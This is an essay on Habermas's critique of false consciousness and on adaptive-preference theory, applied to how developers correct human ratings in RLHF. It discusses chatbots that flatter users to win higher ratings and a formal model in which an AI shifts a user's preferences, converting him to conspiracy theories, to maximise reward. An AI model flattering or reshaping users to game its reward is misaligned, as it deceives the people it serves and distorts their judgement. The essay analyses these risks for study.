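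In his 1971 introduction to a new edition of *Theory and Practice*, Habermas replied by separating three activities that Marxist parties had tended to treat as one: working out a theory, using it to help a group understand its situation, and deciding on political action. Scholars can test a theory among themselves. When they apply it to a group, its members have to examine it and find that it fits their situation. Political action can put people's lives and livelihoods at risk, so no theory can authorise it without the consent of those who will bear the consequences.

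Habermas admitted that a critic has to claim some superiority at the start, since a critic who hadn't noticed something others had missed would have no reason to speak up. But the claim is provisional, and the conversation may prove the critic wrong. He said that in enlightenment there are only participants. He was arguing against the idea, which he associated with Lukács, that a party could represent the workers' true consciousness whatever the workers thought.

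Another critic, Hans Joachim Giegel, had pointed out that a ruling class would never agree to be the patient in the psychoanalytic model. In the reply, Habermas accepted that the model does not fit relations between opponents and applies only where people are willing to examine their situation.

A worker who refuses to discuss the strike therefore can't confirm the charge, and it remains a hypothesis about him. Even the most thoroughly deceived people are still open to criticism, because the critic can publish the accounts, argue in the newspaper and try again next year, but has no right to act as though the worker had agreed.

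### Distorted communication

Habermas still had to explain how conversation could expose an error that had affected the conversation itself. In his 1970 essay *On Systematically Distorted Communication*, he distinguished this case from ordinary misunderstandings, which people notice and clear up, and from lies, which the liar knows about. When communication is systematically distorted, nobody involved notices, and they all believe they understand one another.

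A manager asks her staff for frank opinions. Early on, the people who object to her plans miss out on promotions. Ten years later nobody objects, and most of the staff no longer notice any doubts. They sincerely tell her the plans are good, and she believes they have considered them. A visitor who sits in on one meeting might see the problem immediately.

The essay seems to let an outsider call other people's consciousness false, an authority that Habermas later withdrew from the critic, because its visitor sees what the staff can't. But agreement in a meeting is not suspicious in itself, since the plans may be good. To call the agreement distorted, the visitor needs some idea of what the discussion would have been like without the distortion, and Habermas tried to describe such a discussion.

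### The ideal speech situation

Habermas's description drew on his earlier study of eighteenth-century salons and coffee houses, *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962). People met in these places to discuss books and later politics. Honneth (2026) writes in *The Normative Individuality of the Other* that, in principle, they could discuss any matter of public concern, and every argument carried equal weight whatever the speaker's rank.

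In practice, nearly everyone in the coffee houses was an educated man with property. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics have accused Habermas of paying too little attention to the exclusion of workers and women, though he acknowledged the selective membership and called the public sphere both an ideal and an ideology. This combination is useful for his purposes because a woman shut out of a coffee house could cite its own principle when demanding to come in.

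In the early 1970s he turned the principle into a set of conditions, which he called the ideal speech situation:

- Anyone concerned can start a discussion or keep it going.
- Anyone can make a claim, dispute one or ask for reasons.
- Anyone can say what they feel, want and need, and people do this honestly, without deceiving others or themselves.
- Nobody can give orders or claim exemptions that the others could not claim in turn.

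Under these conditions, only what Habermas calls "the peculiar force of the better argument" would move people to agree. The New York Review of Books compares the idea with older social contract theories. Locke, Rousseau and John Rawls also judged institutions by asking whether free and equal people would have agreed to them.

Habermas argued that anyone who tries to convince someone else already relies on these conditions, so in his view he had not chosen them because he liked them. Suppose the manager tells her board that the staff unanimously support a plan. If the board then learns that she sent the three opponents home before the vote, it will stop treating the result as support. She can't reply that she never promised a fair discussion, because she was using the agreement as evidence that the plan was good, and it is evidence only if people were free to disagree.

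The argument is persuasive about conversations in which people are trying to find out whether something is true or fair. It applies less to bargaining, chatting or giving orders, where people often want something other than the better argument to prevail.

Boucher (2007) warns in *Wrong Turn* that because the ideal is formal, it may not address the social and political conditions that would make free discussion possible. Habermas responds to similar complaints by saying that he is describing an ideal people can use to guide their struggles, whether or not any real debate reaches it. In the manager's office, the staff can use the list above to see what is wrong with their meetings, but not to work out how to get a different manager or what they would think of the plans if they had one.

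### Which interests people would find they share

*Legitimation Crisis* (1973) uses free discussion as a standard most directly. Habermas asks how the members of a society would have interpreted their needs, and which rules they would have accepted, if they had decided together in free discussion and had known enough about what their economy could support.

If everyone could accept a rule under those conditions, it serves a generalizable interest. The worker and the owner might agree to guards on dangerous machines, for instance, because neither wants people to lose their hands. If power had kept the subject off the agenda until then, Habermas would call the interest suppressed. If they can't agree on how to divide the profits, the best they can do is compromise, which Habermas regards as legitimate only if their interests really conflict and neither side can dictate the terms.

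False consciousness then means, more exactly, that the worker takes a rule to be in everyone's interest when it would not survive free discussion. But the discussion has not taken place, so the critic can only guess how it would end. Habermas says a social scientist can put forward such a guess as a hypothesis and look for indirect support in the conflicts that actually break out. To confirm it directly, the people concerned would have to hold the discussion themselves.

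Geuss agreed with part of this. He thought some social scientists were too quick to call all talk of "real interests" paternalism. According to The New York Review of Books, people who go to a doctor expect to hear about needs they didn't know they had. Geuss's other example is someone who wants to spend every waking hour drinking gin. A friend who says this is against the drinker's interests claims no strange authority, because the drinker may well agree after thinking about it.

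He was more doubtful that ideal discussion could determine people's real interests. Part of the difficulty is that the answer depends on which version of the worker takes part. If he enters the discussion as he is, he brings the wants he acquired in the factory town, and the result may reflect the same influences the critic complains about. If he enters as the person he would have become in a freer society, he may want quite different things, but nobody knows what they are.

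Geuss also doubted that the standard applies to everyone. A ninth-century French serf probably did not think that a rule is right when everyone concerned would accept it in free discussion, so a critic who judges the serf's beliefs by that test is imposing an outside standard. Geuss preferred to start from what people already regard as good or bad reasons for believing something. This avoids imposing a standard on them, but it makes it hard to criticise a serf who thinks it right to believe whatever the priest says.

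Habermas's argument about what speakers already rely on gives him a partial reply about the serf. If the serf asks why his rent has gone up, he expects a reason, and he would probably not accept "because nobody dared to object" as a good one. The reply works less well for the question of who takes part. The ideal speech situation is a procedure whose outcome depends on what the participants bring to it, so a critic cannot establish that outcome before the procedure is carried out.

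### Giving up the philosophy of history

Habermas explained in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) why he could not go back to his teachers' standard. They belonged to the Institute for Social Research, whose members included Theodor Adorno and Herbert Marcuse. Max Horkheimer directed the institute in Frankfurt and then in exile in New York.

In the 1930s the members of the Institute judged society by ideals it professed, such as reason, freedom and happiness. They needed a reason to respect these ideals more than others in the same culture, such as obedience or thrift. Habermas recounts in *The Tasks of a Critical Theory of Society* that they relied on Marx's theory of history. According to that theory, industry would soon be productive enough for people to realise the ideals, and social movements would arise to demand this. The theory let critics distinguish what people could be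 from what they were at the time. Without it, he writes, critics would have been "delivered up to the reigning standards" of their own day.

Contrary to the theory's predictions, fascism came to power and the workers' protest failed to appear. The Institute's own studies also led Horkheimer and Adorno to believe that culture was losing its independence and becoming part of the machinery of business and government. If so, the same was happening to the ideals on which they had based their criticism, and to critical thought itself. Habermas concludes that their philosophy of history was "not able to support an empirical research program".

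Habermas looked for a replacement in something people can already do. Competent speakers know, without having studied it, how to reach an understanding with someone and what spoils one. A theorist can describe this knowledge without predicting where history is going. But the criticism it supports is narrower. He says such a theory must refrain from evaluating and ranking whole cultures, epochs and forms of life.

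Critical theory can still identify particular failures. In *The Tasks of a Critical Theory of Society*, Habermas looks for contradictions that arise when deception and self-deception become part of everyday dealings. He rejects measuring a society's ills against "biological" goals, as if it were a body with a normal temperature. A town council that invites comments on a decision it has already made would be an example of such a contradiction. We can see what is wrong with that without knowing the best way to run a town, because the council is relying on an expectation it doesn't intend to meet.

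The change also affected the theorist's own position. Susen (2010), in *Remarks on the Concept of Critique in Habermasian Thought*, quotes a passage in which Habermas assumes that ordinary people can criticise one another. Once theorists grant this, Habermas says, "we lose our privileged position as observers". To understand why the worker opposes the strike, a theorist has to judge whether the worker's reasons are good, and the worker can then judge the theorist's reasons in the same way.

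Habermas says that fragmented consciousness has taken the place of false consciousness. In his account, specialists in law, science and the arts now hold most of the knowledge that could help people understand their lives, and little of it reaches anyone else. People fall back on traditions they no longer quite believe, or their everyday consciousness is, in a phrase that Boucher quotes, "hopelessly splintered".

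Calling a worker's consciousness fragmented is easier to defend than calling it false, because the critic does not have to know what a true consciousness would contain. The critic says that the worker has a payslip, a pension statement and the evening news, and no way of seeing how they are connected. But the worker still did not make this criticism himself. If he is content with the pieces, somebody has to persuade him that he is missing something.

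### The designer in the critic's place

Habermas did not write about preference learning, so his argument applies to it only by analogy. A developer who corrects ratings has a record of what a rater chose and a theory of why the choice differs from what the rater really wants, but not the rater's agreement. The Marxist critic was in much the same position with workers, but usually had to talk to them at some point. The developer can change a number in a training run without the rater ever hearing about it.

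Horter and colleagues' method for reducing the weight of suspect ratings has no step in which anyone tells the rater that the judge suspects a bias. The raters in the experiments were simulated, so there was no person to inform. Evans and colleagues did consult people about Alice's walk, but Alice was fictional, and a panel of observers can't take the patient's role in Habermas's model.

Behaviour can't reveal a preference without a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann left open who should supply it. If Habermas's argument applies here, a developer may propose the assumption but can't also confirm it.

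Their theorem is a problem for this suggestion because raters' answers to a developer's questions are just more behaviour. Habermas's distinction between observers and participants suggests a reason to take the answers seriously, though it doesn't remove the problem. An observer records that a rater said "I misread the question". A participant in a conversation with the rater treats the same words as a reason, good or bad, and can ask which part was confusing. The participant has to assume that people usually mean what they say. That is also a normative assumption, but nobody can argue with someone without making it, including a developer arguing about what raters want.

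Leaving the ratings uncorrected would not satisfy Habermas either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes two views of politics that he criticised in the 1960s. Decisionists treat people's values as brute facts that leaders can only choose between or add up. Technocrats let experts work out the best way to reach goals that nobody discusses, such as growth or stability. Both views leave out the possibility that people might change their minds by arguing with one another.

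Ordinary RLHF looks like decisionism, since it adds up choices and fits a score to the total. A developer who corrects the choices using an expert theory of bias has moved towards technocracy. The comparison is loose, because a reward model does not govern anyone as a state does. Still, neither method has a stage where raters hear each other's reasons. Systems that use AI to mediate group discussion try to add one.

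### A slip, a lapse and a taste

Habermas's requirement makes very different demands on the developer depending on what the developer wants to correct.

Anyone can check the arithmetic in the Linda problem, so a developer has no special advantage in judging it, and a rater who hears the argument will usually agree. The developer can therefore reasonably assume this agreement and correct the error without asking, as a proofreader would correct "teh".

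Only the raters know how they understood the question, so even here talking to them could change the verdict. Consulting everyone about 29,000 questions would be impractical, but a developer could sample the suspect ratings, show those raters the argument and count how many withdraw their choice. If 95 out of 100 do, the developer has good grounds for correcting the rest, but if only 40 do, the developer has probably misunderstood the question the raters were answering.

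A lapse of will is closer to Habermas's own model, because the person often begins the correction. A smoker who wants to quit and regrets each cigarette has already reached the judgment that the method would produce. A developer who builds an assistant for this smoker can ask before hiding the cigarettes, and the smoker can cancel the arrangement.

Asking people can also reveal differences that don't show in their behaviour. The two people in Skalse and Abate's gym example behave identically, but we could probably tell them apart with a short conversation. This works only if they are honest with themselves, and the one who just likes buying memberships may prefer to say that they are about to start exercising.

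The timing of the question causes more trouble, because the smoker may confirm the correction at breakfast and reject it at eleven in the evening. Counting only the breakfast answer assumes that people know best when temptation is far away, which is the view the confirmation was supposed to test. In psychoanalysis a single yes settles nothing, because the patient's new understanding has to last and make a difference to his life. By the same test, the wish to quit would have to last through several evenings as well as breakfasts. For some smokers it will, but where it doesn't, we should conclude that the smoker wants both to quit and to keep smoking.

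The argument is most relevant to liking flattery, because Geuss's three grounds lead to different conclusions there. Suppose the user with the business plan reads that it is brilliant and rates the reply highly. The praise may be untrue, and the user can find this out by checking the costs again. The rating may also serve the company that sells the AI, if flattered users come back more often. But the company's benefit doesn't show that the user is mistaken, because true praise can be good for business too, just as the worker's opinions can suit the owner without being mistaken.

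The origin of a rating matters if the user is mistaken about it. Some participants in Cheng and colleagues' study thought a model with a preset verdict was an impartial adviser. Their situation resembled the stronger version of false consciousness, in which people are wrong first of all about how they came to believe something. Telling these participants how the model produced its reply, and then asking for a second rating, would serve the same purpose as the analyst's suggestion.

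Such a test needs some protection against Grünbaum's objection. If the developer tells a rater paid by the hour that a choice was biased, the rater may agree in order to keep the job. A user may agree because the chatbot giving the explanation has a persuasive manner, which replaces one undue influence with another. Agreement is better evidence if the rater loses nothing by refusing, has seen the opposing arguments, and has some chance of changing the developer's mind. Asking raters is a formality if no answer would lead the developer to drop the correction.

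### Tastes that make no claim on others

Some users will know exactly how the model works and still want the praise. Habermas's argument gives a critic very little to say to them. It concerns claims, which he distinguishes by what it would take to defend them. Someone who says that a plan will make money has to show that this is true. Someone who says that employees should never criticise a plan has to show that this is right, and the employees can demand reasons. A user who says "I like a warm reply" claims only to be sincere. Others can doubt the user's sincerity, but the statement can be valid even if nobody else likes warm replies.

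Discussion has some relevance to tastes. In *The Theory of Communicative Action*, Habermas observes that people explain their likes and dislikes in terms that others may or may not recognise. Most people can understand someone who finds an open landscape calming, but someone enthralled by the smell of rotten apples will have trouble making others understand. If they don't, that person has an unusual taste but is not obliged to change it.

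Geuss makes a related point against Habermas's early work, in which Habermas tended to divide everything into knowledge and arbitrary preference. The New York Review of Books reports Geuss's reply that a very hungry person who decides to eat has not chosen arbitrarily, though eating is not a form of knowledge. Similarly, the user who wants encouragement before a difficult meeting has a good reason, and it isn't the kind that everyone affected would need to discuss and approve.

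Other parts of the argument also don't apply to ratings of chatbot answers. Habermas developed it for beliefs that make people accept the institutions they live under, and most ratings don't have that effect. The worker may lose years of his life to his mistake, while a rater who misjudges one answer loses very little. It would be unreasonable to require the full ideal speech situation before correcting a typing error.

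However, a taste can stop being private once a developer trains on it. The user who clicked on the flattering reply was choosing something to read, but the reward model uses the click as evidence about how the chatbot should answer other people, many of whom would have chosen differently. Some of the people affected never use the chatbot, such as someone waiting for an apology from a user it has flattered. How one system should treat all these people is a question of fairness, and on Habermas's view they can ask for reasons. Letting each user pick a personality, as OpenAI planned, returns part of the decision to private taste, but it gives no choice to the person waiting for the apology.

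A developer might answer that it is only making a product. Newspaper editors often drop popular columns without claiming that readers didn't really enjoy them. The developer's answer is good as long as it speaks only for itself. OpenAI can say that it doesn't want its models to flatter people, publish its reasons, and let users dispute them or leave. None of this requires a theory of what users secretly want. But if OpenAI says that users who enjoy flattery would truly prefer something else, it is making a claim about those users, and they are entitled to answer it.

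## Preferences judged by how they arose

A developer who dislikes flattery could object only to how users came to want it, without guessing what they secretly want. Manipulation, or years without a better option, might be reason enough to discount the resulting preference, even if nobody knows what the person would otherwise have wanted. Geuss thought a belief's discreditable origin was only a warning sign, because people can still check whether the belief is true. A preference is harder to check, so its origin may have to count for more.

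### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes says they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used this fox in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to attack the idea that a society should satisfy whatever preferences people have. On that view, if the fox no longer wants grapes, keeping them from him does him no harm. But he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them, so Elster argues that his indifference can't justify keeping them out of reach.

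Elster defines adaptive preference formation as the adjustment of wants to possibilities by a causal process that the person is not conscious of. This process relieves the frustration of wanting something unattainable. He contrasts it with character planning, in which people deliberately shape their own desires, as the Stoics and Buddhists recommended. For example, someone who can't afford to travel might try to get more enjoyment from walks near home. That person may end up as content as the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, but has chosen the change and is aware of it. Elster adds that planners tend to raise their opinion of what they have, while the fox lowers his opinion of what he lacks.

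He also separates adaptation from learning. Suppose a woman moves from a city to a village and comes to prefer village life. If she would switch back soon after returning to the city, she has only adapted to where she lives. If she has lived in both places and her preference no longer depends on where she is, she has probably learned something about them.

This suggests a test that does not depend on what anyone ought to want. A user who has only ever heard praise could spend a month with a more critical adviser and then choose between praise and criticism. If they went back to praise, a lack of alternatives would no longer explain the choice. The test does not work for every preference, since nobody can try out having children and then return to never having had them. The month might also shape the user's preference by getting them used to criticism, just as they may have got used to praise.

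A bigger problem is that the definition covers changes nobody minds. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum points out that children who want to fly like birds drop the wish as they grow up, and are probably better off. Their wants adjusted to what was possible, without any planning, just as the fox's did. Donald Bruckner argues in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many such preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal should decide which ones. Nussbaum instead judges them by what the person has given up.

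### A list of goods, and what deprived people say

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum describes women in a desert region of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were badly malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They did not protest until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation. Nussbaum judges such cases by a list of ten central capabilities, things that everyone should be able to do or be, such as living in good health and taking part in political decisions. On this view, the women's earlier silence was not a reason against giving them clean water. The list concerns opportunities, so a person with plenty to eat may still choose to fast.

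The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gives an example in which adaptation may have affected how people described their health. In 1944, just after the Bengal famine, researchers surveyed people in Singur, near Calcutta. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with under 3% of the widows, who were generally among the most deprived people in the region. Sen suspects that the widows had grown used to bad health. The widowers may also have complained more readily. A medical examination could settle that, because health can be assessed independently of what people report, but no such examination could show whether a widow's wish to eat less than her sons is distorted.

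Serene Khader warns in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) against assuming that deprived people have lost sight of their interests. A mother who serves her husband and sons first and eats what is left may think she deserves less. Or she may value her own food as much as anyone does, and have decided that she can't risk offending the people who support her. In the second case, classes in self-respect would do nothing for her, while an income of her own might change what she eats within a week. Her behaviour fits both explanations, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

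Uma Narayan makes a similar point about women in a Sufi community in Old Delhi who wore the veil. They complained that veils were hot and restricted their movements, but they also valued the standing that veiling gave them. They had accepted advantages and drawbacks that they couldn't separate, and they could describe both well.

Khader keeps the idea of a good life. She calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, arose under conditions that are bad for flourishing, and is one the person would probably change after examining it and living in better conditions. She wants the account of flourishing to be vague enough for people from different cultures to accept, and she treats the judgment that a preference is inappropriately adaptive as a reason to start talking with the person. So she disagrees with Nussbaum mainly about how quickly an outsider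 may conclude from a poor choice that the person's preferences are distorted.

Both accounts rely on some idea of what people need, as well as on how a preference arose. But they also show that a critic can object to someone's circumstances without overruling what the person chose. The mother should have enough to eat whether she serves herself last from habit or from calculation, and a critic needs to know which it is only if they want to act against her choice.

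### When a preference rests on a false belief

David Hume described a simpler case, in which a desire depends on a false belief. He wrote that he might desire a fruit because he thought it delicious, but "whenever you convince me of my mistake, my longing ceases". He wanted the fruit for a taste it doesn't have, so his reason for wanting it is gone, and nobody has to tell him which fruit he should want instead.

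Dandekar and colleagues give an example that shows the scope of this argument. A rater compares a safe action that earns nothing with a risky action that leads to a win or an equally large loss, depending on how well the AI plays afterwards. A rater who expects the AI to lose 30% of the time should prefer the risky action, because its average value is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the AI actually loses 60% of the time, the average value is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the rater's reason for preferring the risky action no longer holds.

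The correct replacement depends on how much the rater cares about winning relative to losing. If this rater cares three times as much about winning, the risky action is still worth 3 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.6, and the rater should keep the preference for a new reason. A developer who knows only that the rater misjudged the AI can tell that the old label is unreliable, but not what the new one should be. The reasonable response is to correct the rater's belief and ask again, or to leave the label out. To reverse the label, the developer would also need to know how the rater weighs winning against losing.

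The argument applies only if the preference depended on the belief. People often have several reasons for wanting something, and sometimes invent one when asked. If the fox believes the grapes are sour only to console himself, tasting sweet ones might just lead him to find another fault, such as the seeds. A developer can find out whether a belief mattered by correcting it for some raters and comparing their choices with those of raters who were told nothing.

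The standard is again the facts and the person's own reason for choosing, as it was for users who mistook flattery for an honest assessment. One false belief is enough to invalidate a reason based on it, so the developer doesn't need a theory of what the person would want with full information.

### Comparing options without knowing the best one

Sen offers another way to criticise something without describing its perfect replacement. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he argues that a theory of a perfectly just society is neither necessary nor sufficient for deciding which of two real arrangements is more just. Knowing that the *Mona Lisa* is the best picture in the world doesn't help someone choose between a Picasso and a Dalí, and people can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing that Everest is the highest.

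Sen argues that the option closer to the ideal is not always the better one. A person who prefers red wine to white may still prefer white wine to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture is more like red wine.

Applied to preferences, the argument would let a critic call one way of forming a preference better than another without knowing what a perfectly free person would want. For example, a user who has tried two advisers is in a better position to compare them than a user who has tried only one. This seems right, and it removes the objection that nobody can call a preference distorted without first finding the undistorted version.

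But a comparison still needs a standard. For the two mountains, people agree on how to measure height. The judgement about the two users assumes that experience of both advisers improves a choice, which is plausible for advisers and less so for addictive drugs. Sen accepts that people will apply several reasonable criteria and that these will sometimes conflict. He suggests ranking two options where the criteria agree and leaving them unranked where they don't. A critic therefore needs a standard, though not an ideal, and that standard may not settle the hard cases.

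### When the learner changes what it learns

The fox's grapes were out of reach by accident, but a recommender system or chatbot can affect the preferences that its developer uses to judge it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model of this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Like earlier models, it has states and actions, but the person's reward function can change over time, including through the AI's actions. Each possible condition of the person, written θ, has its own reward function, so one person may give the same event different scores at different times.

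In their main example, an AI decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want them at first, and scores the first showing −100. That showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later one +100. If the AI stops, Bob returns to his original state. Each step of doing nothing scores 0, while showing the material totals −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. An AI that maximises the total over three or more steps will therefore convert Bob, although he objected at the start.

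This total, which scores each step by what Bob wants at the time, is roughly what recommender systems maximise when rewarded for clicks over a long period. Carroll and colleagues compare it with seven alternatives.

| Criterion | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Encourages the system to create wants that are easy to satisfy |
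| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores earlier objections to being changed |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock early wants in place, or make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the system | Rules out helping people improve on that course, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how their wants develop | Often allows only doing nothing |
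| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Makes the system less capable, and clickbait still pays |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person | Somebody has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often allows only doing nothing |

Counting only Bob's final opinion makes matters worse, because the system then has an incentive to convert him even if it has only one step. Counting only his first opinion protects him if he starts out uninterested in conspiracies, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one and convert him again if he loses interest.

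A system that optimizes initial reward can also push people away from the wants it is supposed to respect. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition encourages him to write. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores every further step −10, but the system keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

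The privileged-reward criterion most resembles the attempts to correct people's biases. Carroll and colleagues place the work of Evans and colleagues under this criterion because that work treats one set of wants as the real one. They do not object if the chosen reward leads to good results, but choosing it is a normative decision.

ParetoUD resembles Sen's proposal to act only where the criteria agree. The system may act only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, it picks one for which no other passing policy would be better for one version without being worse for another. Bob's original self objects to the conspiracy theories, so the system leaves him alone. However, a single dissenting version can block almost anything, including help that most versions would welcome.

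Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer already knows every reward function and how each one changes. That assumption removes the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified. But even a designer who knows exactly what Bob wants before and after his preferences change still has to decide which set of preferences should count.

The fact that the system caused Bob's later preference doesn't settle whether the influence was bad. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. Suppose a child hates her first piano lesson and loves all the later ones. Her scores are the same as Bob's, but most parents would call the change education. Elster's test doesn't separate the two cases either, since Bob has also lived both ways and prefers the conspiracy theories whenever he is under their influence. The false-belief argument is a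 better candidate, because Bob's new taste depends on false claims, while the child's depends on what playing the piano is like. The model doesn't represent this difference, so a designer has to add it.

### Teaching raters to fit the model

Developers usually try to fit their model of how people choose to the people who give the ratings. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to get people to give ratings that fit the model. They say their aim is to change how people express their preferences without changing what they want.

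Participants first learned to drive a van around a grid, where moves cost points and reaching a destination earned them. They then compared pairs of short routes. One common model assumes that people prefer the route with the higher score so far (partial return). Another assumes that they prefer the route with fewer bad decisions (regret). In most of these experiments, the route with less regret was the one after which a higher final score was still possible.

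The two rules can give different results. Suppose each move costs 1 point, each coin earns 1 and the destination earns 50, and both routes start ten moves from the destination. On the first route, the van makes three moves away from the destination and collects three coins, scoring 0. On the second, it makes three moves towards the destination, scoring −3. The first route has the higher score so far, but from there the van can finish with at most 50 − 13 = 37 points, compared with 50 − 3 − 7 = 40 on the second.

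The researchers tried to move people towards one rule or the other by showing them the relevant number for each route, by teaching them the rule, or by changing only the question. In the last experiment, the control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table gives the share of choices that matched each rule.

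| Intervention | Score so far: control group | Score so far: influenced group | Fewer bad decisions: control group | Fewer bad decisions: influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Teaching the rule | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Teaching the rule, then changing the task | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

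All four interventions moved people's choices significantly towards the score so far. Only the first two moved choices significantly towards the other rule, which people already followed more often without an intervention. The first experiment had about 40 people in each group and the others had nine or ten, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain. The statistical tests also treated each choice as a separate observation, although each person made dozens.

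Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues often learned a better reward function from the influenced choices. When they taught people to follow the score so far, though, the choices matched that rule much better than the control group's did but produced worse reward functions. In another test, where some squares moved the van to a random place, a question intended to encourage one rule significantly moved people towards a different one.

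Participants in the second experiment also rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 6.3 for the rule about decisions and 4.2 for the rule about the score so far, although people had followed both rules about equally often. A rater can therefore apply a rule reliably while having doubts about it that the recorded choices will not show.

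Training raters is a possible response to Armstrong and Mindermann, because it makes an assumption about the planner true instead of guessing it. This was harmless in the van experiments, since the researchers had set the points and could check what they recovered against them. Nobody sets the points for a business plan, so that check isn't possible. If a developer told raters to choose the reply with fewer factual errors, the labels would probably be more consistent. But they would be poor evidence about which reply the raters would have liked, even if they were good evidence about errors.

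### When the question creates the preference

All of these arguments assume, as Horter and colleagues do, that the person had a preference before anyone asked about it. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave reasons to doubt this in 1971.

Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of gambles with almost the same average value. For example, one gamble might give a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, worth $3.95 on average, while the other might give a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, worth $3.94. People often chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer gamble. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

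A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. If so, there is no more reason to treat one answer as the underlying preference than the other. Calling the price distorted would treat the choice as the standard, and someone could just as easily do the opposite.

Ghafouri and colleagues apply this research to RLHF and propose treating each kind of answer differently. They would exclude or give less weight to answers from raters who have no view, and would interpret constructed preferences with caution. If a badly designed question produced the answer, they would have researchers fix the question. In their proposal, only preferences that pass the consistency tests count in full.

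The boundaries are not sharp. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable. They object that the usual formula would treat the answers the same way if the 25% came from guessing or from the order in which the replies appeared on the screen. The consequences can be large. When they removed the least consistent raters, average harm ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

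If a question helps to create the answer, whoever writes the question is partly responsible for the answer. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest? RLHF as Survey Design and Content Moderation*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF is partly survey research, because developers select people, ask them questions and combine the answers, and partly content moderation, because the result determines what a chatbot may say. They find that developers usually tell raters in advance what counts as good behaviour, then filter out disagreement or collapse it into a single verdict. They conclude that current practice falls short of the standards of survey research in defining whose opinions it measures and in showing that the questions measure what they are supposed to.

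D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth also read OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards and judge that companies disclose too little for outsiders to assess these choices. This matters more if preferences are constructed. When raters already have firm views, a better question can correct the errors introduced by a poor one. When they don't, changing the instructions may change the views themselves, and an outsider who can't see the instructions can't tell how much of the answer came from the company.

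In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) argue for relying less on observed choices. They point out that most of the errors survey researchers worry about, such as people's tendency to agree or to pick the first item on a list, are bias rather than noise. They prefer to start from explicit principles because they think people are fairly good at stating rational rules and bad at following them. But the wording of a question about principles can affect the answer too. Rodemann and colleagues themselves cite a study in which the preferences people showed in conversations with chatbots differed from those they had stated in an earlier survey.

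People usually have some stable preferences even when they have no stable full ranking. Almost everyone would choose a gamble that wins more and loses less, however a researcher asked. The participants who reversed their rankings still wanted money and disliked losing it. Similarly, a user with no settled view of two replies may firmly want the bank to approve a loan. That preference can be a reason to reject a reply that hides a mistake in the costs, but it doesn't determine how warm the reply should be.

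"Correction" is the wrong word for the part of a preference that did not exist beforehand, because the rating had nothing to depart from. Suppose a user says in a survey that they want honest criticism, and a week later rates a flattering reply higher than a critical one. A developer could treat the survey answer as the truth and the rating as a lapse, or the reverse. The developer could also show the user both and ask which one the chatbot should follow. The user's choice would be a new decision, and the developer should record it as one.

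## What a fully informed self would want: idealised preferences

A cafeteria director finds that customers take cake or fruit, whichever comes first on the counter. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler used this example in a 2003 paper, and again in their book *Nudge* (2008), to argue that she can't avoid influencing what people eat. Even if she wants to give customers what they would choose on their own, their choice depends on where she puts the food.

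Sunstein and Thaler advise her to make customers better off "as judged by themselves". The customers' choices support both arrangements, so this judgement has to rest on something else. Sunstein and Thaler measure expressed preferences against the decisions people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. If people have these idealised preferences, a critic has a standard even where the way of asking seems to create the answer, as it did with Lichtenstein and Slovic's gambles.

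### A rule that never overrules a choice

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, compare options without idealising anyone. They separate the things a person chooses between from what they call ancillary conditions, which are features of the situation that may affect the choice but shouldn't matter to someone judging the result. The order of the food is one. An option is then better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. In symbols,

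x P* y if y is not in C(X, d) for any situation (X, d) in which X contains both x and y

where P* means "is better than", X is the set of available options, d is the ancillary condition, and C(X, d) contains the options the person is willing to choose.

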